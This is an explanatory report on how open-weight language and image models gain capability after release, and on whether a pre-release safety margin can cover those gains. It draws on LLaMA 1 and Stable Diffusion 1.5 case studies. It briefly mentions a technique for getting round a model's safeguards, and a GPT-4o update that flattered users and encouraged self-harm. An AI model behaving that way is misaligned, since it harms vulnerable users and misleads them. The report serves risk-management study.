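# How open-weight AI models gain capability after release, and whether a safety margin can cover it

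## Why a released model keeps changing and what a margin has to cover

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of them are not strictly open source, because their developers don't release the training data and training code. But other people can improve a model with the parameters alone, without the developer's help or knowledge, and some released models have kept improving this way for years. Before release, a developer worried about dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, has to judge both what the model can do now and what other people may later enable it to do.

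### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output improves, and when training stops, the weights are a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB, which fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training without having to repeat it.

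Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires a broad base of information (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model, and many now also train it to reason at length before it answers. Each fixed set of weights saved along the way is a checkpoint. Developers often publish both the base and the instruction-tuned checkpoints, and other people can start their own training from either.

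Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. It can change every weight, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on that people can share as a separate file. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. The teacher may be newer than the student. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Continued pretraining resumes large-scale training of a released model on new text or code, often in one language or subject. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones with a common ancestor,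 by averaging or similar arithmetic. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative of the original.

Elicitation is a wider term that covers any method of getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by training, prompting, giving it tools, or building a better harness, the software that runs the model through a task. Many of these methods raise scores substantially without changing the model's weights. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI measured the same gpt-oss-120b weights at 50.4% with low reasoning effort, 92.5% with high reasoning effort, and 97.9% with high reasoning effort and tools.

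### Why a release cannot be undone

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because researchers at Amazon had found a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order unjustified, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reproduced the findings, trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic could take these steps only because it had kept the models' weights and controlled where they ran.

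A developer can take none of these steps once a model's weights are open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it released gpt-oss-120b, which has since had over 3 million downloads a month from one site. OpenAI knew beforehand that it could not reverse this release, and warned in the model card that it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access afterward.

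The most obvious reason is that people keep copies. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. Motivated users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads slows the model's spread, and that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. These measures seem worth having, though neither removes the copies already on other people's machines.

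A developer also cannot monitor how people use released weights or trace a case of misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Some researchers embed fingerprints in the weights so that they can identify derivatives of the model, but fingerprints are harder to sustain in open models than in hosted ones. A fix to the model also reaches only the people who choose to install it.

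Releasing the weights weakens retesting most of all, and this matters most for margins. A test before release covers only one checkpoint. The company behind a hosted model can repeat the test whenever a new technique appears and act on the result. The developer of an open model can retest its own copy, but it may never hear of the best derivative and could not withdraw that derivative anyway, so its judgement at release has to hold for as long as the weights stay useful.

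Not everyone can use the largest released models, because they need a good deal of hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### The release condition

The problem has a simple formal statement. Let *c* be the model's tested capability at release, on some measure of a dangerous skill. Let *K* be the threshold, the level that the developer has decided released weights must not pass. Let *G*(*T*, *B*) be the largest gain that anyone with a budget of *B* achieves within *T* years of release. Release is safe on this count only if

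*c* + *G*(*T*, *B*) ≤ *K*.

The margin is the distance *K* − *c*. Nobody knows *G* on the day of release, so the developer has to estimate it. Because the release is permanent, the margin has to exceed an upper estimate that the true gain is unlikely to pass, rather than a central estimate.

*G* can be written out more fully. Call *D*(*T*, *B*) the set of all systems that people build from the released weights within *T* years at a cost of no more than *B* each, counting derivatives, harnesses and the unmodified model itself. If *s*(*d*) is the score of system *d*, then

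*G*(*T*, *B*) = max *s*(*d*) − *c*, with the maximum taken over every *d* in *D*(*T*, *B*).

A longer period or a larger budget can only add systems to the set, so *G* never falls as *T* or *B* rises. Careless testing can also inflate *G*. If someone had tested gpt-oss-120b on AIME only at low effort, *c* would have been 50.4, and *G* would have included 42 points that a user could gain by changing the effort setting.

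A released model may have little room to improve before it reaches a safety threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A developer that had set its threshold at the expert score would have left a margin of at most five points to cover everything people might do with such a model after release.

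The condition is deliberately narrow. It is the kind of concrete, testable criterion that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks developers to use in release decisions, but it leaves out several things that a decision should weigh. It holds *K* fixed, whereas Tse and colleagues would let the threshold depend on how well society can absorb the harm, which may change while the weights circulate. It also leaves out the benefits of a release and its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models already make possible. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the permanence of a release as one of several downsides in a formal model, and finds cases in which withholding a model holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A developer with good evidence of that kind could reasonably release a model that fails the condition, but should say that it is accepting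 the risk that someone may cross the threshold.

### Why the largest gain, and why a period and a budget

The average derivative of an open-weight model is a poor guide to what the best ones can do. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports tests of more than 2,000 models from four families on a mixture of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge questions. In the family descended from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the average derivative got 60.1% right, the best official version 71.3% and the best derivative 74.7%. The average is low because many uploads are poor or broken, and a developer that looked only at it would conclude that the public makes its models worse. On school mathematics problems, one rarely downloaded derivative scored 96.0%, against 83.2% for the most popular versions. Over 90% of the outstanding models identified in the study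 had no documentation of the relevant strength, so a developer that relied on download counts and model descriptions would probably have missed them.

The top score among several hundred candidates is partly luck, which could account for some of the 3.4-point lead on the full mixture. Luck is a poor explanation for nearly 13 points in mathematics, but training on questions close to the test may raise a score by more than it raises ability. The study may also understate the possible gains, because it covered only models that people had uploaded and compared them at equal running cost. It therefore left out private derivatives and the gains from better harnesses.

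A margin should cover the most that anyone can get out of a model, even though that person will usually be a harmless researcher, because others may be able to use the result. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers: ordinary users who do not modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine and public tools, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They argue that the links between the tiers matter more than any tier alone, because a professional team can do the difficult work once and publish the product for ordinary users to download. The case for using the maximum is weaker when an improvement is expensive and stays private, because then it matters a great deal who made it.

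The budget also has to be chosen carefully because a group with enough money can train a comparable model from scratch and doesn't need the released one. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. As *B* approaches that sum, *G* increasingly measures what money can buy rather than what the release made possible. But a budget set too low excludes the teams whose work others later download.

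A margin has to cover a stated period because new teacher models, training methods and data keep arriving, and a fixed sum tends to buy more computing each year. Without an end date, there may be no margin large enough. Commey recommends that a release review estimate the capability a release would add "over a stated horizon". The right horizon depends partly on how long people keep working on old models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Hugging Face which found that developers engage intensely with a model on release and quickly move on to newer ones. Most of the growth in capability would then come early, but a single team could still raise the maximum later by returning to an old model with a better method.

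### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test of a dangerous skill is scored from 0 to 100. The developer sets the threshold at 70 and its model scores 52, so the margin is 18 points. All the figures here, including the forecast gains in the table, are invented.

| Budget per project | Gain within 1 year | Best score | Gain within 3 years | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 | 56 | 9 | 61 |
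| $100,000 | 10 | 62 | 17 | 69 |
| $10 million | 15 | 67 | 24 | 76 |

Over one year, the model passes at every budget. Over three years, it passes by one point at $100,000 but fails at $10 million, where a model would have needed to score 46 or less at release to pass. Whether the same model passes therefore depends on the choice of *T* and *B*.

Now suppose that 100 groups work on the model for three years. Ninety gain nothing, nine gain 5 points each, and one gains 24. The average gain is 0.69 points, far below the margin of 18, but the largest gain exceeds the margin and produces a system that scores 76.

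The forecasts are uncertain too. If the developer's best guess is a 17-point gain for $100,000 over three years, but it sees a one-in-ten chance of 22 points or more, then the release that appeared to pass has a one-in-ten chance of ending at 74 or above. The model would have had to score 48 or lower to leave room for a 22-point gain.

Test scores are an awkward unit for measuring capability gains, because going from 52 to 61 may be much easier than going from 61 to 70. Some researchers instead use compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the model as much as an enhancement does.

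To fill in such a table with real numbers, in either unit, a developer would need to know how large the gains from each method have been and what they cost. It would also need to know whether anything in the original pretraining limits those gains, and how many years they continue after a release.

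## The derivatives of LLaMA 1 in the year after its leak

Much of the early evidence on post-release gains comes from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta meant to share only with researchers. The weights leaked in March 2023, and within weeks people were running them on laptops and turning them into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. Several developers thought their derivatives came close to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Later tests showed that most did not, though training aimed at a single skill sometimes raised scores a lot.

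### The leak

On 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter model (13B) outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. Meta licensed the weights for noncommercial research and decided case by case who could download them.

That arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies soon spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server that Meta could have asked to delete them. In a letter to Meta that June (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the spread predictable and asked what the company had done to prevent or track it. By then Meta could do little about the copies. A developer that lets many approved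 people download weights should probably assume that everyone will get them, and set its safety margin on that basis.

### Running the models on a laptop

Meta's files stored each weight in 16 bits, so the 7B model took up 13 GB and the 65B model took up 120 GB. Quantisation shrinks the files by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. The scale factors bring the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

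On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp* (2023), a program for running a 4-bit LLaMA on a MacBook, noting that he had written it in an evening and that it might not work correctly. The next day another programmer, Simon Willison (2023), ran the 7B model on a laptop from a 4 GB file. Willison's post *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that by 14 March the model was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token (a word or part of a word) per second.

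Rounding reduces accuracy slightly. The June 2023 documentation for *llama.cpp* gives the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The 7B model scored 5.91 at 16 bits and 6.16 at 4 bits. The 13B model at 4 bits scored 5.39 in a 6.8 GB file, about half the size of the unrounded 7B model. Someone short of memory therefore did better with a larger model rounded to 4 bits than with a smaller unrounded one. Rounding also cut the 7B model's time per token on the test laptop from 127 to 55 milliseconds.

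Quantisation slightly lowers a model's best score, but it lets people with ordinary computers get nearly the same performance as people with expensive ones. It also made derivatives easy to try, and by June Gerganov's program supported nine derivatives or groups of them, including Chinese and French versions. The program has long outlasted LLaMA 1, which prompted it, and Willison notes that Gerganov's company has since joined Hugging Face.

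### Chatbots trained on a stronger model's answers

LLaMA was awkward to use as a chatbot because Meta had released only base models. The cheapest remedy was to fine-tune it on answers collected from a model that already followed instructions. Researchers called this simple form of distillation imitation. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) published a recipe for it, *Alpaca*, on 13 March. They took 175 human-written instructions with answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate thousands of similar ones.

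LMSYS, a team from several universities, followed with *Vicuna* (2023) on 30 March. The team trained the model on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so the answers cost it nothing. In April, *WizardLM* (2023) introduced a way to make the examples harder, in which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions over four rounds, adding constraints or reasoning steps. Guanaco, released in May, was trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that quantises the base model to save memory.

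Orca, from Microsoft in June, was a much larger effort. Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large and varied set of complex questions with detailed explanations (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*).

| Model | Base | Training examples | Reported cost | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 from text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | Blind comparison by five of its authors | 90 wins to text-davinci-003's 89 |
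| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations | About $300, training only | Marks from GPT-4 on 80 questions | 92% of ChatGPT's total |
| WizardLM | LLaMA 7B | 70,000 from ChatGPT | 70 hours on 8 V100 chips | Blind comparison by ten annotators on 218 instructions | 28.0% wins to ChatGPT's 40.8% |
| Orca | LLaMA 13B | 6 million from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 200 hours on 20 A100 chips | Exam questions and reasoning problems | Roughly equal to ChatGPT |

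The tests of Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM all measured which answers a judge preferred, which is a poor substitute for checking whether the answers were correct. LMSYS called its evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics or code. Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's score is less impressive than it sounds, because even LLaMA 13B without any fine-tuning got 513 points from GPT-4, about 74% of ChatGPT's 693. The scores also depended on which models were compared, since Vicuna got 704 points when GPT-4 saw its answers beside Alpaca's but 638 beside ChatGPT's.

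The annotators in the *WizardLM* paper preferred ChatGPT overall, but on the hardest instructions they preferred WizardLM by 42.9% to 35.0%. It seems more likely that they had trouble checking hard answers than that a 7B model was better than ChatGPT at hard tasks and worse at easy ones.

### Style and knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B, and the older GPT-2, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared an imitation model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

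The same models did no better than the LLaMA they started from, and sometimes worse, on factual knowledge and coding benchmarks with known answers. Performance improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

The crowd workers seem to have been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the raw LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation model explained a point about machine learning in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was entirely wrong. A reader who did not know the subject could easily have missed the errors.

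A narrower experiment in the same paper matters more for a safety margin. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and training on general ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 15. Gudibande and colleagues then used ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test. Training on those raised the score to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

Answer format probably explains part of both changes, since the test requires an exact short answer and models trained on chat data learn to write at length. But people who want a dangerous capability are likely to want one skill rather than a general rival to ChatGPT, so the failure of broad imitation should reassure a developer less than the paper's title suggests.

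General chat data may also have raised capability more than Gudibande and colleagues found. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets and then on mixtures of them. The table gives some of their scores. A coding problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

| Training data added to LLaMA 13B | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics | Reasoning (BBH) | Coding |
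|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 28.6 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 |
| Worked solutions written by people | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 23.7 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

Training on ShareGPT conversations raised all four scores. Part of the gain on the knowledge test may again reflect better form rather than more knowledge, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no sample questions on that test, whereas Gudibande and colleagues gave five. Form doesn't explain the gain in mathematics, where the score nearly doubled even though the prompts included eight worked examples both before and after training. Training on the Alpaca data, by contrast, made LLaMA worse at mathematics and reasoning, despite Alpaca's 90 wins to 89.

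Training on the worked solutions improved mathematics more than training on any set of chatbot answers, so a large gain did not always need a stronger teacher. With the mixture, LLaMA 13B's mathematics score rose from 14.5 to 40.5 within four months of the model's release, a gain of 26 points that would have exceeded a 20-point safety margin. Its reasoning score rose by only four points. Across all the derivatives tested, up to 65B, the best model on each test reached an average of 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's.

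Like Gudibande and colleagues, Wang and colleagues concluded that the base model mattered a great deal. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, whose 7B model had been trained on twice as much text as the original 7B model. Fine-tuned on the same mixture, the new 7B model averaged 45.7 across the tests, slightly ahead of the old 13B model's 45.2.

Orca's results partly weaken the imitation critique, because it roughly matched ChatGPT on benchmarks with right answers, where earlier imitation models had done badly. Davidson and colleagues cite the critique's point that imitation may help only on tasks the training data cover, but they found Orca "remarkably general" and equated its gain with that from about ten times more training compute.

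If Orca's 6 million training answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, as Davidson and colleagues assume, its training set was 40 times the largest that Gudibande and colleagues tried. They had argued that closing the gap would take a vastly larger and more varied dataset, so Orca contradicts their title more than their argument. Orca was still cheap by the standards of pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, its 4,000 chip-hours of training would cost $8,000, plus the cost of the teachers' answers.

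### Merging derivatives

Everyone who fine-tunes the same base starts from identical weights, which makes it possible to combine the results by arithmetic. Subtracting the base's weights from a derivative's leaves a record of everything the fine-tuning changed. A merge adds the changes from several derivatives back to the base:

merged model = base + λ Σ (derivative − base)

The sum runs over the derivatives, and λ sets how strongly to apply their changes. Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.502 in a derivative for mathematics and 0.499 in a derivative for coding. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.500 + 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.501. Repeating this calculation for every weight produces the new model, with no further training.

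Merging usually fails for models that have no common ancestor, because separately trained networks can store the same ability in quite different weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each weight still has roughly the same function in every derivative of a model. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning typically changed a weight by less than 0.002, whereas continued pretraining could change it by around 0.03.

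Most of the small changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights also turned out to be unnecessary. A method called DARE discards a random share *p* of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.9, about one change in ten is kept and multiplied by ten, so the expected effect stays the same. Fine-tuned models lost little capability when treated this way, and they interfered less with each other when merged.

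Yu and colleagues tried DARE on three 13B derivatives of Llama 2: a version of WizardLM, a mathematics model called WizardMath, and a coding model.

- WizardLM merged with WizardMath scored 3.18% higher in school mathematics than WizardMath alone.
- All three together scored 3.10% higher than WizardLM at following instructions.
- WizardLM merged with the coding model scored 19.57% higher than the coding model on a programming test.

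The 19.57% is a comparison with the coding model only, and WizardLM may already have been better at programming than that model. On this evidence, merging mainly combines several skills in one model and improves some of them slightly.

Merging nevertheless makes the largest gain hard to forecast. It runs on ordinary processors and uses models that other people have already paid to train. Even with λ fixed, ten derivatives of one base allow 1,013 merges of two or more, and a developer that tested each derivative separately would not have tested any of these merges.

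### LLaMA beside a small open model of 2026

These scores are all out of date. The best mixture brought LLaMA 13B to 40.5 in school mathematics, whereas even the most popular versions of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2% in tests by Kahana and colleagues. The set-ups may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Llama 3.1 is itself no longer recent, as it dates from 2024.

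In November 2026, Willison posted about Qwen 3.8 27B interpreting the weights of other models while running on a laptop. At 4.5 bits per weight, that model would take up about 15 GB, less than the second-largest LLaMA did in 2023. None of the LLaMA derivatives described here came close to that ability. They don't show how far the original weights could go with the teacher models and training methods of 2026, and few people have much reason to find out while better base models are free.

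## Four years of additions to Stable Diffusion 1.5

People kept working on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that makes pictures from written descriptions, long after better models appeared. Runway published its weights on 20 October 2022, according to the upload history at Hugging Face (2022), and researchers were still building on them in November 2026. Additions by other people let users control pose and layout, make consistent pictures of a chosen person or object, and create short animations, none of which the original model offered.

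### The model at release

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the developer mixes each picture *z*₀ with random noise *ε* to get √*a* · *z*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*, where a smaller *a* means more noise, and the network learns to predict *ε*. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which influence every prediction through cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion uses the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which reduces computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, the compressed version is 64 × 64, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

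The released model could produce photorealistic pictures from any text, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, but prompts gave users only loose control. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) notes that a prompt can hardly express an exact pose or a complex layout, so users had to rewrite prompts and try again many times. Users also could not get the same dog or the same clock twice. According to *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), even the most detailed description may produce objects that look different each time. The model also made only still pictures.

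### DreamBooth

DreamBooth teaches a model one subject from three to five photographs. The user picks a rare token, a short string that the model associates with almost nothing, and labels every photograph with the token and an ordinary noun, such as "a V dog", where V stands for the token. Fine-tuning on the labeled photographs teaches the model to associate the token with that dog. Afterwards, the prompt "a V dog on the beach" produces an image of the same dog on a beach, even if none of the photographs were taken there.

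Training on so few pictures can make the model draw every dog as this one. Ruiz and colleagues therefore had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs before training, and mixed them in:

total error = error on the subject's photographs + λ × error on the generated pictures

With λ = 1, about 1,000 training steps were enough, and they took five minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip.

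Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, which learns a new token but leaves the model's weights unchanged. On a measure of how closely generated pictures resembled the subject, DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.668 and Textual Inversion 0.569, while real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774. In a study with 72 participants, people preferred DreamBooth for likeness in 68% of judgements and Textual Inversion in 22%, and were undecided in the rest.

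The method relies heavily on what the base model has already learned. In a small test on Google's Imagen, likeness was 0.744 when the label contained the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. Given a few photographs of a cat from the front, the model could produce convincing pictures of it from behind, because its earlier training had included many other cats. The method worked less well for rarer subjects and unusual settings.

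### LoRA

The original DreamBooth changes all the weights, so each new subject produces another full-sized model. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed for language models, avoids this. They hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

Most of a network's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Take one with *d* rows and *k* columns, and call it *W*₀. Full fine-tuning can change all *dk* numbers. LoRA's add-on is the product of two thin matrices, which the software adds to *W*₀:

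*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r*, the rank, is small. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together hold *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. For *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

*B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W*₀, and the model then runs no slower than the original. Subtracting *BA* restores the original model. Multiplying *BA* by a number between 0 and 1 weakens its effect.

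Despite the restriction to low rank, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning in the original tests. On eight tests of language understanding, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with a LoRA of 0.8 million trainable numbers, against 88.9 with full fine-tuning of all 355 million. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

People often combine the two methods on image models by using DreamBooth's labels and training only a LoRA. *Adapters as Data* (2026) draws on a public set of 64,974 such LoRAs, each made to reproduce one person's face. They have rank 1, the lowest possible, and their base model is Realistic Vision, itself a community derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

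Both papers came out before Runway released the model, so a developer who followed the research in October 2022 could have predicted that users would soon personalise it cheaply. The next addition was harder to foresee.

### ControlNet

ControlNet, which Zhang and colleagues published four months after the release, lets a user fix an image's composition by supplying another picture, such as a sketch, a map of edges or distances, or a stick figure in the desired pose.

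Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 25 blocks. ControlNet locks all of them and makes a trainable copy of 13, the twelve that encode the picture and the one in the middle. The copy receives the extra picture, and its output is added to the locked network's. For a single block the calculation is

output = *F*(*x*) + *Z*₂(*F*′(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*)))

where *F* is the locked block, *F*′ its copy, *x* the normal input and *c* the extra picture in encoded form. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At the first training step the second term is therefore zero, and the output equals that of the untouched model. The connecting layers can still learn, because the first adjustment to a weight depends on the signal coming into it rather than on the weight's own value.

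Without the zero start, random signals from the new layers damaged the copy early in training, and the results dropped to about the level of a much simpler design. The network with the zero start made good pictures throughout training, but it didn't follow the extra picture for thousands of steps. It then suddenly began to do so, usually before step 10,000.

Twelve people ranked pictures that five systems had made from hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best score. ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for following the sketch. The best earlier method averaged 3.21 and 3.28, and needed different settings to reach each score. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ControlNet for the newer Stable Diffusion 2 and compared it with an official model that took the same kind of depth map. Training the official model had required thousands of chip-hours and over 12 million pictures. Training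 theirs required 200,000 pictures and five days on one consumer graphics card, and people who tried to tell the two models' pictures apart were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

Standard quality measures showed none of this improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of plain Stable Diffusion, which was given only text, with those of ControlNet, which was also given maps showing where each object should go.

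| Measure | Plain Stable Diffusion | With ControlNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match between picture and prompt (higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted aesthetic appeal (higher is better) | 6.32 | 6.31 |
| Statistical distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 6.09 | 15.27 |

A developer that tracked only these three scores would have concluded that ControlNet did nothing or made the model worse. A separate test measured how well the objects in the finished pictures overlapped the requested areas. ControlNet scored 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for the best earlier system and 0.58 for real photographs. Control was far from perfect, but plain Stable Diffusion could not take such a map at all. The gain *G* can look like zero if a developer measures capability on the wrong scale, even while people are learning to do something new with the weights.

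### Animation and faster generation

*AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added motion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 nine months after its release. The team inserted new layers that pass information between the frames of a clip, and trained them on a large collection of videos while keeping the image weights fixed. The videos were of lower quality than the images used to train Stable Diffusion, and many had watermarks. So before training the new layers, the team trained a LoRA to learn those flaws, which they removed when generating.

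The motion layers then worked in other people's derivatives of the same base model without further training. Participants ranked the animations against those of two other methods, with 3 as the best score. AnimateDiff averaged 2.83 for smoothness, while the next best method averaged 1.62. It scored 2.28 for preserving the derivative's style, below a rival's 2.62. An additional LoRA, trained for one or two hours on as few as 20 to 50 clips, could teach the motion layers a camera movement such as a zoom.

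ControlNet also works in derivatives without retraining, and Guo and colleagues combined it with AnimateDiff to guide an animation. One person's derivative could therefore gain pose control from one team and motion from another, though none of them had planned for the others' work. The motion came from training on new videos, so no test of the original weights could have revealed it.

Later work also reduced the number of denoising steps. For ordinary generation, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used 15 steps when they tested popular derivatives in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. A consistency model, which developers can make by distilling an existing diffusion model, turns noise into a finished picture in one step or a few. *CCM* (2023) reports that a ControlNet trained on a diffusion model could be attached directly to a consistency model and keep broad control of the content, but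 the pictures often looked unrealistic. Few-step distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to run a model, so it raises what a user can do with a fixed amount of compute more than it improves the best possible picture.

### How long people kept building

Much of the sharing takes place on Civitai, a website for image models that opened in November 2022. *Civiverse* (2024) and *Stylus* (2024) give early figures for the site, and Wagner and Cetinic counted everything on it in January 2025. Those counts include derivatives of newer models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, as does *Customization under Fire* (2026), which covers another sharing site, LibLib.

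| Date | Count | Base models covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 13,400 pictures posted a day on Civitai | All | *Civiverse* |
| April 2024 | Over 100,000 LoRAs on Civitai | All | *Stylus* |
| June 2024 | Over 120,000 pictures posted in one day on Civitai | All | *Civiverse* |
| January 2025 | 221,304 add-ons and 9,948 complete models on Civitai | All | Wagner and Cetinic |
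| Around January 2025 | Over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| July to August 2025 | 261 new LoRAs in a month on LibLib | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | *Customization under Fire* |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounts for a large part of the mixed counts. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that it was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, and at least 22 of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's list were made for it. The list is skewed towards older add-ons, which have had longer to collect downloads. Researchers still used the model as a standard base in 2026, for example in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

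Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed available on Hugging Face after Runway took down its own page for the model. One copy, *stable diffusion v1 5 archive*, which someone else uploaded, notes the removal and describes the model as several major generations behind. Another has been listed with 2.36 million downloads.

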